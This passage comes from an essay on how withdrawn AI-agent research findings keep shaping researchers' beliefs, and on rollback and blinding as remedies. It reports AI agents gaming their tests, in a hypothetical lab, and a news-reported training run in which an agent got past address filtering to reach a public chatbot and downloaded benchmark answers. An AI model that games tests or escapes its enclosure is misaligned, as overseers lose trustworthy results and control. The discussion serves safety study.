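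Writing may also have given people their own reasons for the opinion. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism. She said people might have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or found the AI's arguments easier to recall. In each case, the opinion would keep some support even if the AI were discredited. Something similar may have happened to the students in the firefighter study who wrote an explanation before learning that the cases were fake.

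It is also unclear whether all of the shift was contamination. The debriefing told people that the AI was biased, but a biased AI can still make good arguments. One suggestion was that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. A person might reasonably find that convincing whoever proposed it, and would then endorse the influence. However, an earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain the effect.

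An experiment that gave the same warning before both kinds of task would resolve much of this uncertainty. For now, a laboratory might expect a warning to help somewhat when staff check whether probe X separates two sets of examples, but less when they decide whether method Y deserves another year of funding.

### What a correction can undo

Unlike a warning to be careful, a good correction tells people what was wrong and gives them a reason to think otherwise. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) tested corrections with a new version of the firefighter study. The 366 participants rated the relationship between risk-taking and success among firefighters, on a scale where 4 means no relationship and 7 a strong positive one. They then read a page and a half about a study which found that risk-takers do better,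 and afterwards learned that the study was invented. Their average rating rose from 4.26 to 5.55 after the reading and fell to 5.10 after the retraction, so the retraction by itself removed only about a third of the effect.

The researchers then concentrated on the 251 people whose opinions had moved towards the false claim and stayed there. They divided them into four groups:

- People who filled in an unrelated questionnaire remained 1.19 points above their original opinion.
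- People who wrote down at least three arguments for the opposite view remained 0.78 points above it.
- People who read an explanation of how beliefs can outlive their evidence remained 0.76 points above it.
- People who read three arguments for the opposite view, a technique called counter-speech, ended up 0.12 points below it, which is close enough to be chance.

Siebert and Siebert (2024), in *Enhancing misinformation correction*, repeated this with 876 people and a fabricated article claiming that companies with remote workers are more productive. The retraction removed a little over a quarter of the average shift. Among the 364 people who were still at least half a point away from their original opinion, those who received no further correction ended up 1.41 points above it. The difference was 0.84 points for people who had the bias explained to them, 0.49 for those who received counter-speech,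 and 0.11 for those who received both.

These results are impressive, but an average can return to its starting point even if some people's opinions do not. In the group that received both treatments, individual changes in opinion had a standard deviation of about one point on the seven-point scale. Some of that variation is probably noise, since the researchers asked different questions each time, but some people may well have corrected too little and others too much.

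Counter-speech also works by pushing beliefs in the opposite direction. Participants in the firefighter study had no good evidence either way, so the opposing arguments may have replaced an unsupported opinion with one that only looked like their original one. A laboratory that answered every withdrawn finding with a case for its opposite would run the same risk. The 2024 study also tried arguing that the original claim was wrong without arguing for the opposite, and this worked about as well.

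Both studies took most people about 20 minutes, so they provide little evidence about what happens later. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) showed people invented news stories about COVID-19, such as one about a leaked report of problems with a vaccine, gave everyone a detailed debriefing at the end of the session, and contacted them a week later. Among the 1,547 people in the final sample, false memories of the stories and belief in them had declined, and small effects on planned health behaviour had disappeared. Greene and Murphy also cite a six-month study in which debriefed participants were less likely than newcomers to report a false memory of a story they had seen.

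Greene and Murphy debriefed every participant for ethical reasons, so they had no undebriefed group to show how much people would have forgotten in a week anyway. The participants had read only a few short stories, and the original effects on behaviour were small. They also became less willing to believe new fake stories. That is useful against fake news, but a laboratory would not want its staff to become equally suspicious of sound findings.

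The debriefing after the news stories seems to have worked where the one after the essays failed. Greene and Murphy point out that a general debriefing is typically not enough, and that it usually has to debunk the specific misinformation. A specific correction helps meet Wilson and Brekke's conditions for undoing an influence because it tells people which belief to revise and in which direction. Dana could revise her belief about probe X if the laboratory told her that the probe failed because the agent had trained it on the test examples, but an email saying that some of last month's findings were unreliable would give her very little to work with.

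### Leaving with different questions

These corrections all targeted claims that someone could state, but a framing may never be stated as a claim. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a senior neuroscientist who uses AI feedback on grant proposals. She was not worried about its influence because she kept her mind active and did not feel bound by the comments.

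Requarth accepts that an expert can probably tell when a suggestion gets the science wrong, but noticing that their view of the whole problem has changed is a different skill. If an AI points out a weakness in a draft, the author starts thinking about that weakness whether or not they like the proposed solution. Someone can therefore reject every suggestion and still end up thinking about different questions.

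Suppose Dana asks an AI to comment on her plan for studying why models lie. It suggests three ways to make a lie detector work on longer conversations. She thinks all three are naive and spends the afternoon designing a better method. She had meant to study whether the model's training had taught it to lie, but she does not get back to that question. The AI changed what she worked on, but a record of accepted suggestions would show no influence because she accepted none of its ideas.

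A human colleague's comments could have had the same effect, and the new question might be better than the old one. The change would count as contamination only if Dana would not endorse it after seeing what had happened. So Requarth's argument shows how an influence could go unnoticed, but not how often this happens or whether it usually makes research worse.

Most experiments on exposure to AI ideas have not measured how much influence remains after the AI is withdrawn. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked more than 800 volunteers to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre. Before answering, the volunteers saw examples from earlier participants, in some conditions mixed with a few or many ideas from ChatGPT-3.5, now a very old model. The researchers scored how original each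 answer was, how much the answers in a group differed, and how closely each answer resembled an AI example.

Seeing many AI ideas did not make people's own ideas more creative, but it made the group's ideas more varied. This is some evidence that AI does not always narrow people's thinking, although Ashkinaze and colleagues cite other studies in which working with AI reduced variety. When the AI ideas were labeled, people seemed more likely to adopt them for the harder objects, but the experiment used only five objects and the researchers call this finding speculative.

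Ideas can vary in this way and still share a framing. A laboratory's staff could propose 40 very different lie detectors and might score well for diversity, even though every proposal assumed that the problem is detection. Ashkinaze and colleagues also did not remove the AI examples and later ask people to approach the same object again.

An experiment listed in the same repository as *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* comes a little closer to Requarth's concern. In it, 200 people wrote self-introductions with an AI that favoured suggestions about their interests, their work or hospitality. The researchers concluded that such tools may change which topics people discuss. But this experiment too tested what people wrote with the AI's help, so it does not show what they would have chosen to write about without it the next day.

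The experiment with ambiguous tissue samples is probably the closest thing to a test of what influence remains. After the AI was withdrawn, people still showed its bias in cases the evidence didn't settle. But the experimenters had fixed the question and the two possible answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether the AI had changed the questions people ask.

### Would scientists be different?

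Expertise is not always much protection, although scientists know much more about their subject than an online participant knows about an invented disease, and have better reasons to check. Requarth describes an experiment in which researchers altered the listed prices of houses. Those prices influenced experienced estate agents as much as they influenced students. The students admitted it, while the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

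In another study, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance, and the six most skilled were worse at detecting difficult cancers with it. Six people is a very small group, and neither study tested how much influence remained after the misleading information was removed.

One case does suggest a lasting change in professionals. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the criteria behind the predictions. If the model was good, this could have made them better clinicians. However, the study covered only one group and lacked the controls of an experiment.

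*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026) is the largest study of how scientists respond to AI ideas. Bao, Wu and colleagues used 26 language models to generate hypotheses from the background and central puzzle of recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They sent each paper's authors five of these hypotheses to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how favourably they would view adopting the idea. 6,749 scientists provided 25,139 sets of ratings.

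Scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even after Bao and colleagues controlled for the scientists' ratings of each hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability. They also rated similar hypotheses as more likely to be true but less novel. The researchers treat this as a bias, and it may partly be one, but the scientists had already written a paper on the question. If their own hypothesis had done well, they had good reason to think a similar one was probably true.

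This preference could still make contamination harder to notice. Researchers will be less resistant to an AI finding that fits what they already think, and will more easily mistake it later for their own idea. The study did not test this, because it collected ratings only once and did not measure whether reading the hypotheses had changed anyone's views.

Senior scientists, measured by how often others in their field cite them, were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas. The difference was small, and was greatest in the social sciences. Seniority did not affect how the scientists rated the quality of the ideas. This reluctance might protect senior scientists from some bad conclusions, but not necessarily from influence on their framing, since Requarth's neuroscientist was also senior and felt free to ignore the AI's comments.

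Bao and colleagues also looked for changes across whole fields, using about 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of papers whose abstracts reported a null result, a finding that an effect or relationship was absent, had been rising but fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The language models in their survey proposed null hypotheses less often than the scientists did.

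Perhaps researchers who get their ideas from AI are less likely to ask whether an effect is absent. If so, AI is changing how research is framed on a very large scale. But AI tools might just omit null results when they help write abstracts, and other things have changed since 2022. We can't tell from counts of published papers what their authors believed or which questions they considered.

A better test would follow scientists who use AI in their own field and look for changes in their thinking they had not noticed. In May 2026, Requarth wrote that nobody had yet run such a study.

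People seem harder to sway when they already have an opinion on the subject. In the two studies by Siebert and Siebert, the false article about remote work moved people by 0.74 points on average, and the one about firefighters moved them by 1.29. Siebert and Siebert suggest this was because most people already had a view about remote work. They also report that fewer people kept a biased opinion after the retraction, 42 percent against 68.5 percent, but this comparison is less useful because they required a larger change in the second study before counting someone as biased.

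Dana's expertise might therefore protect her fairly well from a false claim about a method she has used for ten years. It would probably protect her less from a claim about a probe that an agent invented last week, and many unvetted findings will be of that kind.

The short delays in these experiments make it even harder to say how long the effects would last in a research laboratory. With more time, Dana might forget the withdrawn finding, or new experiments might correct her. She might also forget that it was withdrawn and remember only the finding, which Greene and Murphy describe as a "sleeper effect". No participant in these experiments spent the following weeks designing studies around what they had read, or explaining it to colleagues who then built on it.

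## What does rolling back a research programme leave behind?

The hypothetical laboratory that studies lying has withdrawn its agents' 200 findings and wants to return to where its research stood before it received them. To roll back the research, someone chooses a date, traces everything that depends on the discredited work, discards it, restores the earlier state and restarts the research. This works fairly well for files. But many of the laboratory's 40 staff spent March reading or hearing about the findings, and they will still remember them when the research restarts.

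### Back to the end of February

The agents delivered their first findings on 1 March. The logs show them gaming the tests from 9 March, and the staff noticed on 31 March. Rolling back to 8 March would keep a week of findings that may be sound, but the agents could have been gaming the tests earlier without the logs showing it. Rolling back to the end of February is safer, but it would discard that week's findings and whatever the staff built on them. Queen and colleagues had an easier choice with their research system, because an audit had traced the problem to a particular round.

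No single rollback date works for all the staff. Dana read about probe X on 3 March, while a colleague first heard of it over lunch on the 20th. Dana may also help choose the date. If she still half believes in probe X, 8 March will seem more sensible to her because it saves the early work on the probe.

Suppose the laboratory picks 28 February. Its provenance record links the 200 findings to twelve scripts, three datasets, a retrained model, two draft papers and the decision to stop funding method Y. Some of these will be false alarms, such as a script that mentions a finding in a comment without using it. The record also misses anything nobody wrote down, such as a remark in a meeting that questioning models was a bit old-fashioned, which led a new colleague to choose another project.

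The staff then move all these items to an archive that nobody may build on. This removes the written conclusions, but not the attitudes to methods that people picked up during the programme. By the end of March, some had stopped rerunning experiments because the agents' summaries seemed reliable. Others may now distrust every kind of probe, although the agents' faulty testing is weak evidence against probes in general.

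Restoring the earlier state brings back the code, data, saved models and written conclusions exactly as they were on 28 February, along with the research plan, which still includes six experiments on method Y. But nobody collected data on method Y in March, and the person who knew how to run those experiments has joined another team. The plan is officially in force again, but the staff keep postponing the six experiments.

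### How old beliefs get into new work

When the research restarts, the staff have ten experiments to assign. In February they would have given five to detecting lies and five to finding out whether training causes them. Now they give seven to detection, because they spent March thinking about detectors and have plenty of ideas. All seven may be well designed, and none relies on a withdrawn finding. The staff can't tell from the results that the balance has shifted, because an experiment on detectors provides no information about the training experiments that nobody ran.

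Leftover beliefs can also affect when people stop testing. Suppose a test wrongly passes a useless probe one time in ten, and its errors are independent from one attempt to the next. Staff who expect a probe to work will suspect a mistake when it fails, so they try again, up to three times in all. This raises a useless probe's chance of passing to 27 percent. With method Y, they stop at the first failure. If the test passes a working method four times in five, they have a one in five chance of rejecting method Y even if it works. A second attempt would have cut that to one in 25. Repeating a test after a surprising failure is good practice, and it skews the results here only because the staff find one method's failures more surprising than the other's.

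Ambiguous results may be a bigger problem. The earlier calculation of Dana's odds showed that a few strong tests can outweigh a leftover belief, but it assumed she reads each test correctly. Suppose she sees five results that are equally likely whether or not probe X works, and reads each one as favouring the probe by 3 to 2. If she began at even odds, she ends at about 7.6 to 1, or 88 percent confidence, without having seen any evidence for the probe. More data of this kind would make her judgement worse. The people who kept sorting ambiguous tissue samples the AI's way after it was gone may have been doing something similar, although they were classifying pictures, not accumulating evidence for a hypothesis.

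Finally, people may demand more proof for claims that don't fit what they already think. If Dana accepts that a detector works after one good experiment but wants three before accepting that method Y works, claims about detectors will enter the laboratory's new record more easily.

These four effects are predictions, and the numbers are invented. Staff recently embarrassed by a batch of bad findings may be unusually careful for a while, at least about similar findings.

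### What an exposed reviewer's endorsement is worth

Suppose the restarted laboratory produces 200 new findings about detectors, half of them true, and asks one person to review them. In this invented example, a clean reviewer, who never read the withdrawn findings, endorses 90 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones. An exposed reviewer finds claims of this kind more plausible and endorses 95 percent of the true ones and 40 percent of the false ones.

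| | Clean reviewer | Exposed reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| True findings endorsed, out of 100 | 90 | 95 |
| False findings endorsed, out of 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Chance that an endorsed finding is true | 90% | 70% |
| Chance that a rejected finding is true | 10% | 8% |

How strongly an endorsement supports a finding depends on the rate at which the reviewer endorses true findings divided by the rate at which they endorse false ones. For the clean reviewer this ratio is 0.90 / 0.10, or 9, so an endorsement turns even odds into 9 to 1, or 90 percent. For the exposed reviewer it is 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, so an endorsement turns even odds into about 2.4 to 1, or about 70 percent.

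The exposed reviewer misses fewer true findings, so a laboratory that checked only how many true findings its reviewers had rejected would prefer the exposed one. The exposed reviewer's rejections are also slightly more reliable, because someone inclined to say yes needs a strong reason to say no. The laboratory could therefore keep trusting Dana when she rejects a new detector and be more careful when she approves one. For a finding in favour of method Y, the pattern might reverse, making her approval more informative than her rejection.

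Even odds may be too optimistic for a programme that has just had to withdraw 200 findings. If only one new finding in five is true, the clean reviewer's endorsement raises the probability that a finding is true to 69 percent. The exposed reviewer's endorsement raises it to only 37 percent, so a finding endorsed by that reviewer is still more likely to be false than true.

If the laboratory knew that only 70 percent of the findings the exposed reviewer endorsed were true, it could manage the bias by asking for a second test where 70 percent isn't enough. The damage comes from assuming that 90 percent are true. The laboratory would then plan its next experiments expecting one in ten endorsed findings to be false, when the real figure was three in ten.

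### Why a few weeks matter

The laboratory can choose how far back to roll its files, but doing so does not reduce the number of people who have already heard about the findings. That number depends on how quickly the laboratory discovers the problem.

Suppose five of the 40 staff read the findings in the first days of March. Everyone then has one conversation a week with a randomly chosen colleague, and anyone who knows about the findings passes them on. If f is the share of staff exposed, the share a week later is f + f(1 − f). The first term is the share already exposed. The second is the unexposed share, 1 − f, multiplied by the chance f that the colleague they talk to is exposed.

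At the start, f is 5/40, or 0.125. After one week it is 0.125 + 0.125 × 0.875, which is about 0.23, or nine people. The number rises to 17 after two weeks, 26 after three and 35 after four. Finding the problem after two weeks instead of four would have left 23 people who had never heard of the findings, instead of five. This matters a great deal if the laboratory later wants reviewers or a new team with no exposure.

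Real conversations are not random, and a single message to the whole laboratory could expose everyone in a minute. A dull finding might never spread beyond its first readers. If only a quarter of the conversations passed the findings on, about 11 people would be exposed after four weeks instead of 35. Exposure also doesn't always lead to contamination, and someone who heard one sentence about probe X over lunch may hardly have been influenced.

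If nobody announces the withdrawal, people can keep telling each other about probe X after the report on it is deleted. By the formula, word of it will have reached 39 out of 40 people by the fifth week.

In published science the delays are much longer. A study described in The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* compared problematic papers that had received a retraction or other editorial notice with papers that had not. In both groups citations peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined at similar rates. The researchers found little evidence that the notices made a meaningful difference. They were not surprised, because the notices came years after publication, when the papers were probably already embedded in the literature.

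Other estimates of retraction's effect are more encouraging. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Illinois, and her colleagues cite three earlier studies that compared retracted papers with similar ones and estimated that retraction reduced later citations by 35, 46 and 65 percent. Timing could account for some of the difference, since a retraction notice can prevent few citations if it comes after most of them have been made.

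### A trial that outlived its retraction

Schneider's team also studied the best-documented case of a retracted finding that stayed in use. In 2005 a Japanese group led by Wataru Matsuyama published a clinical trial that appeared to show that omega-3 fats helped people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a serious lung condition. The journal retracted the paper in 2008 because the group had falsified data. Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, uses the case to argue that once other work has incorporated a finding, news of its retraction is rarely passed on with it.

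Schneider and her colleagues followed the paper's citations through 2019, 11 years after the retraction. They could read what 112 later publications said about the trial, and 107 of those did not mention the retraction. Forty-four of the 107 described the trial in some detail, so their readers could have learned its false results without opening the original paper.

More than 2,500 papers cited those papers in turn. The team read 152 that seemed relatively likely to repeat the trial's claims and judged that 23 possibly did. False claims can spread to work that never cites their source, so a laboratory planning a rollback will miss some of the affected work if it traces only direct dependants. But the team found no sign of the claims in most of the 152, so discarding everything downstream would destroy a lot of work for little benefit.

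The citations alone do not show what their authors believed. Some may have known about the retraction and still thought that omega-3 worked, but many probably did not know. A researcher could have saved a copy before 2008 or copied the reference from another paper. Databases were often little help. When Schneider's team tested eight of them, only one reliably led readers to the full retraction notice. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, attributes such citations to carelessness.

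People who don't know about a retraction need to be told, and software can help. The reference manager Zotero now marks retracted papers in a user's library, according to the Illinois News Bureau. A laboratory with 40 staff can tell everyone much more easily than a scientific field can, because it can call them all into a room. It might inform nearly all of them in an afternoon, yet some who accept the announcement might still think that probes are the right approach.

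Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, studied people who did know about the contrary evidence. In their first experiment, 96 Americans recruited online imagined learning of a remarkable social science finding from a prestigious journal and then coming across a report that it did not hold. They rated how likely the original finding was to be correct in four situations:

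- When the report appeared in a low-ranked online journal and the original researchers said nothing, the average was 79 percent.
- When it appeared in the same prestigious journal as the finding, the average was 50 percent.
- When it appeared in the low-ranked journal but the original researchers accepted that they had been wrong, the average was 42 percent.
- When it appeared in the prestigious journal and the researchers accepted it, the average was 16 percent.

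Much of the 79 percent could be reasonable belief rather than stubbornness, since unknown researchers in an obscure journal may well be wrong. The 16 percent is a better guide to what remains after a real withdrawal. The participants were also judging an imaginary finding they had known about for a minute or two, not one they had worked on for a month.

A third experiment asked 73 people with at least a master's degree in a social science about a real study of what Americans think about inequality. On average, they began 74 percent confident in the finding. Learning that later researchers had concluded it was invalid lowered their confidence by 21 points if the criticism appeared in the same journal and by 9 if it appeared in a lower-ranked one. A detailed account of both studies' methods lowered it by a further 11 and 14 points respectively, leaving it at roughly 40 to 50 percent. Some of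 that remaining confidence may be fair too, since the original researchers had not conceded, and the two sides went on to debate the finding in the journal.

In a laboratory, it matters who announces a withdrawal and where. If Dana presented probe X at the weekly meeting, she should probably be the one to explain there how the agent's test went wrong. An email from an administrator could persuade fewer people, even if it contained the same facts.

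Hu gives an older example of a scientist who would not concede, the chemist Justus von Liebig. He taught that protein fuels muscular work, and in 1865 he began selling a meat extract based on this theory. That same year, Adolf Fick and Johannes Wislicenus climbed a Swiss mountain on a protein-free diet, and their measurements indicated that fats and carbohydrates had supplied the energy. Liebig defended his theory aggressively. According to Hu, it shaped research agendas for decades, though a profitable product must have helped it last.

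### What OpenAI paused

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI went through something like the mechanical half of a rollback. On 20 September, one of its agents was training on a task that required it to find information about a person, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent tried to reach other search engines directly. The agent later found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot.

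According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the run after two and a half hours. From 20 September to 1 October, it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models, investigated the cause, and added blocks at two independent layers. IANS reports that the pause also covered running these models with tools.

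Public products such as ChatGPT continued as normal, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press, 2026).

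On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a fuller account of its precautions. A long summary in 日本時事新聞 covers the isolation of models during training, the monitoring of their behaviour, the reviews they must pass before staff or the public may use them, and a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The summary does not cover conclusions that staff had already drawn from the paused models.

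This is only a mild criticism, because OpenAI was dealing with an agent that had got out of its enclosure, and nothing in these reports suggests that the incident left anyone with false beliefs about research. But a similar run easily could. According to IANS, the agent had guessed that its task was related to a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, and had downloaded the benchmark's questions and searched them for an answer. If an employee had seen high scores from a run like that and concluded that the training method was good at teaching models to search, abandoning the run would not have corrected that belief.

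The period in which staff start using a new model for their own work may matter more. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model at that stage can access OpenAI's source code and internal Slack messages, and that the company gives particular weight to detecting data that leaves the company or goes to someone who should not have it. Contamination instead passes from the model to the employee, so a monitor looking for leaks would not flag an employee reading a plausible but mistaken analysis.

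### Why roll back anyway

Even if a rollback does not change what people already believe, it can prevent new people from being exposed to the findings. A colleague who joins the laboratory in May will not find the March findings in the shared folder. If staff also know that the findings were withdrawn, they are less likely to repeat them as fact, so the findings spread more slowly through conversation.

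A rollback also removes faulty tools, which can do damage much faster than a biased person. Dana might review five findings in a week, while a broken scoring script that the agents wrote in March could score thousands of results in a night. Each conclusion the staff drew from those scores would be another false belief to correct. Deleting the script stops this, whatever the staff think of probe X.

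Tracing the dependent work also helps people see which of their beliefs to doubt. Dana can check her beliefs against a list showing that the March findings were used in two draft papers, a retrained model and the decision about method Y, and she may realise that her low opinion of method Y dates from the same month.

Such a list works better if people write down their assumptions before anything goes wrong. OpenAI had a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. According to IANS, the company said it "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". When the agent reached the chatbot, OpenAI could identify the assumption that had failed. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a training run of this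 kind on the most advanced models.

A research group could borrow the idea by having staff write down, before restarting, what they believe about probes and method Y and where they think each belief came from. They would get some of the sources wrong, and they might omit a framing that everyone shares. Still, an entry such as "method Y is a dead end, source unknown" would be a good reason to run at least one of the six postponed experiments.

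The staff should also remember some of what happened in March. The plan restored from 28 February includes giving the same agents the same task with the same scoring rule. If the staff carried it out with no memory of what happened, the agents would probably game the tests again. Queen and colleagues could tighten their system's restrictions before the rerun only because they remembered why the first attempt had failed. OpenAI's plan to add safeguards to its new run depended on the same kind of memory. People would endorse the influence of such memories on their judgement, so it isn't contamination.

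They can draw too broad a lesson, though. Schneider and her colleagues mention that a retraction is thought to depress research in closely related fields as well, even though that work may be sound. The laboratory could make the same mistake by dropping all probes because of one gamed test.

The worst outcome is probably that the laboratory announces a successful rollback and everyone assumes the problem is gone. Reviewers who read the March findings would go back to reviewing, and others would give their endorsements the usual weight. The laboratory could reduce this risk with little effort by noting beside each new endorsement whether the reviewer had read the withdrawn work. If the reviewer had, then under the invented rates above, a colleague would know to treat an approved detector as 70 percent likely to work instead of 90, and perhaps to test it once more before building on it.

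## Does keeping reviewers blind protect their judgement?

Blinding means withholding specified information from reviewers until they have recorded a judgement. It is too late to blind Dana to the March findings, because she has already seen them and the laboratory cannot make her forget them. Blinding could still help with the few colleagues who never heard of those findings, and with everyone, including Dana, when the agents deliver their next batch.

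Forensic scientists and physicists both have blinding methods. A mistake the FBI made in 2004 strongly influenced the forensic one.

### The wrong man's fingerprint

After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the Spanish police sent the FBI images of a fingerprint from the investigation. FBI examiners matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but the print was Ouhnane Daoud's. According to the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the authorities held Mayfield for 14 days, and the FBI later apologised to him and his family.

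The first examiner, Green, had marked seven features of the Madrid print, places where a ridge ends or splits, so that a computer could search the prints of more than 47 million people for similar ones. Mayfield's was one of the candidates. In its 2006 report, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that after seeing Mayfield's print, Green changed the type or position of five of the seven features, making them fit Mayfield better. Daoud's prints later showed that Green had been right the first time about four of the five. Green also marked five more features as matching, but these correspond to nothing on Daoud's finger.

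Two colleagues then agreed with Green, and both knew his answer before they looked. One of them, the unit chief Wieners, told the investigators that knowing it had biased his review, because he thought highly of the people who had already reached that conclusion. An international panel of fingerprint experts called the later checks "tainted" and recommended that verifiers not know earlier conclusions.

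A blind verifier might still have made the same mistake. The two men's prints were unusually similar, and ten features of the Madrid print roughly fitted both. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error, partly because the official verifier declined an interview and had left no notes. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert, also matched the print to Mayfield, so pressure from FBI colleagues can't be the whole explanation. But Moses also knew the FBI's answer and later described how his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification," although the Spanish police knew that answer and still disagreed with it.

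The unit's general record may be a better reason to worry. Since taking over in 2001, Wieners had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. Perhaps the first examiners were very careful because they knew someone would check their work. Still, if a laboratory's reviewers endorse every finding they see, true or false, their endorsement doesn't change the probability that a finding is true.

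### Recording the evidence first

Linear sequential unmasking would have made Green's changes obvious. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes the procedure, the examiner studies the trace from the crime scene by itself and writes down its features before seeing any reference material, such as the suspect's fingerprints. The examiner may still revise the first analysis, but only within limits, and must record each revision. Green's file would have shown that he changed five of the seven features after seeing the suspect's print, always toward a match, and even someone who knew nothing about fingerprints could have asked why.

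Such a record also helps the examiner. The FBI did not require Green to document what he saw before the comparison. The Inspector General points out that without these notes, an examiner may lose track of which features came from the trace and which were suggested by the suspect's print. The participants in *The AI Memory Gap* had a similar problem when they tried to remember which ideas were theirs.

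*Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI Laboratory emphasized a linear approach more, partly in response to the Mayfield findings. An expanded version of the method covers all the information an examiner needs, including relevant information that could bias them. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that examiners should start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information, so a forensic pathologist would begin with the body.

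A lot of evidence shows that early information distorts forensic judgements. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. It also describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners who heard that an earlier match had been a mistake tended to abandon a match they had previously made themselves.

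There seems to be less evidence that particular remedies improve decisions. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* tested a different remedy, in which mock examiners received the suspect's print mixed with prints from other people. The examiners made substantially fewer false matches to innocent suspects, but the researchers did not find the method better overall. Stephens and Neal (2026), in *A Digital Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded Toolkit for Information Management In Forensic Psychology*, plan to have about 600 evaluators try the expanded method on mock cases. The study will examine how people order the information and whether the toolkit is usable, which will not by itself show whether judgement improves.

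### Hiding the result until the method is fixed

*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how an experimenter whose result disagrees with accepted theory looks for a bug, usually finds one, and keeps fixing bugs until the result agrees well enough. Even if every fix is correct, stopping once the answer looks right introduces bias. Similarly, the laboratory's staff retested a failed probe but tested method Y only once.

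In a blind analysis, the team settles its method before it can see the result. One technique is a hidden offset, a secret number that software adds to the final answer. Suppose a team expects a value of about 5.0 and its analysis gives 5.4. The software adds 1.9, so the team sees 7.3. Nobody on the team can tell whether the actual result is close to 5.0, so they have to judge the analysis by other checks. When they are satisfied, they remove the offset.

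However, if a correction moves the displayed figure from 7.3 to 7.1, the team still learns that the result has fallen by 0.2. *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies* (2014) describes a second offset that also hides these changes.

Searches for rare events need another technique, because the question is whether a signal exists. The team knows in advance where in the data a signal would appear, and hides that region in a closed box. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives the example of a search for a rare decay of a particle called the kaon. The researchers kept the box closed until they had fixed their method, event selection rules and background estimate. Teams generally make the box somewhat larger than the region they finally use, so that they can also set the exact boundaries without seeing the data inside.

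*Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) says that a procedure is fully blind only if the collaboration agrees to accept the result without changing any step of the analysis.

Some physicists think the drawbacks of blinding outweigh its benefits. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that there is surprisingly little evidence of experimenter bias in physics, and that blinding makes it harder to study unanticipated errors or follow up surprises that appear only after unblinding. But there are at least some signs of bias. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* mentions particle properties whose measured values changed greatly over the years, but never by more than one standard deviation at a time, and a set of measurements that agreed with theory far too well given their stated uncertainties. The objection about surprises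 is a good one, but a team that finds an obvious mistake after unblinding can correct it and publish both results, as long as it says which one was blind.

The laboratory could use this method to compare probe X with method Y. A colleague would label the two sets of results A and B and keep the key, and the staff would decide how to score them and how often to repeat a failed test. They could no longer give the probe three attempts and method Y one, because they wouldn't know which was which. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) applies similar logic to AI-assisted social science by having people make key decisions before the estimates are visible, although the researchers did not observe how people made those decisions.

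Coded labels work best when the answer is a number or a category. They are not much use for judging whether method Y deserves another year of funding, because nobody can discuss its prospects without knowing which method it is. Bernauer, Cline and Atac (2023) point out in *Blinding for precision scattering experiments* that a blinding scheme also has to prevent people from releasing the result by accident. Accidental release is easier to prevent with a number in a file than with a finding that colleagues discuss informally.

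### What a laboratory can withhold

An AI agent's report contains several things that could sway a reviewer, and the laboratory can hide some of them.

| Withheld from the reviewer | Influence it blocks | Influence that still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's conclusion | The pull of a ready-made answer | Hints in the question and in the choice of data |
| Its confidence | The pull of a high or low number | An assured tone in the argument |
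| Its reasoning | Persuasion by a fluent argument | The bare answer, if the reviewer sees it |
| Its authorship | Trust or distrust of AI in general | Everything the report claims |
| The fact that the question came from an AI | Trust or distrust of the question because of its source | The question itself, with its categories and options |

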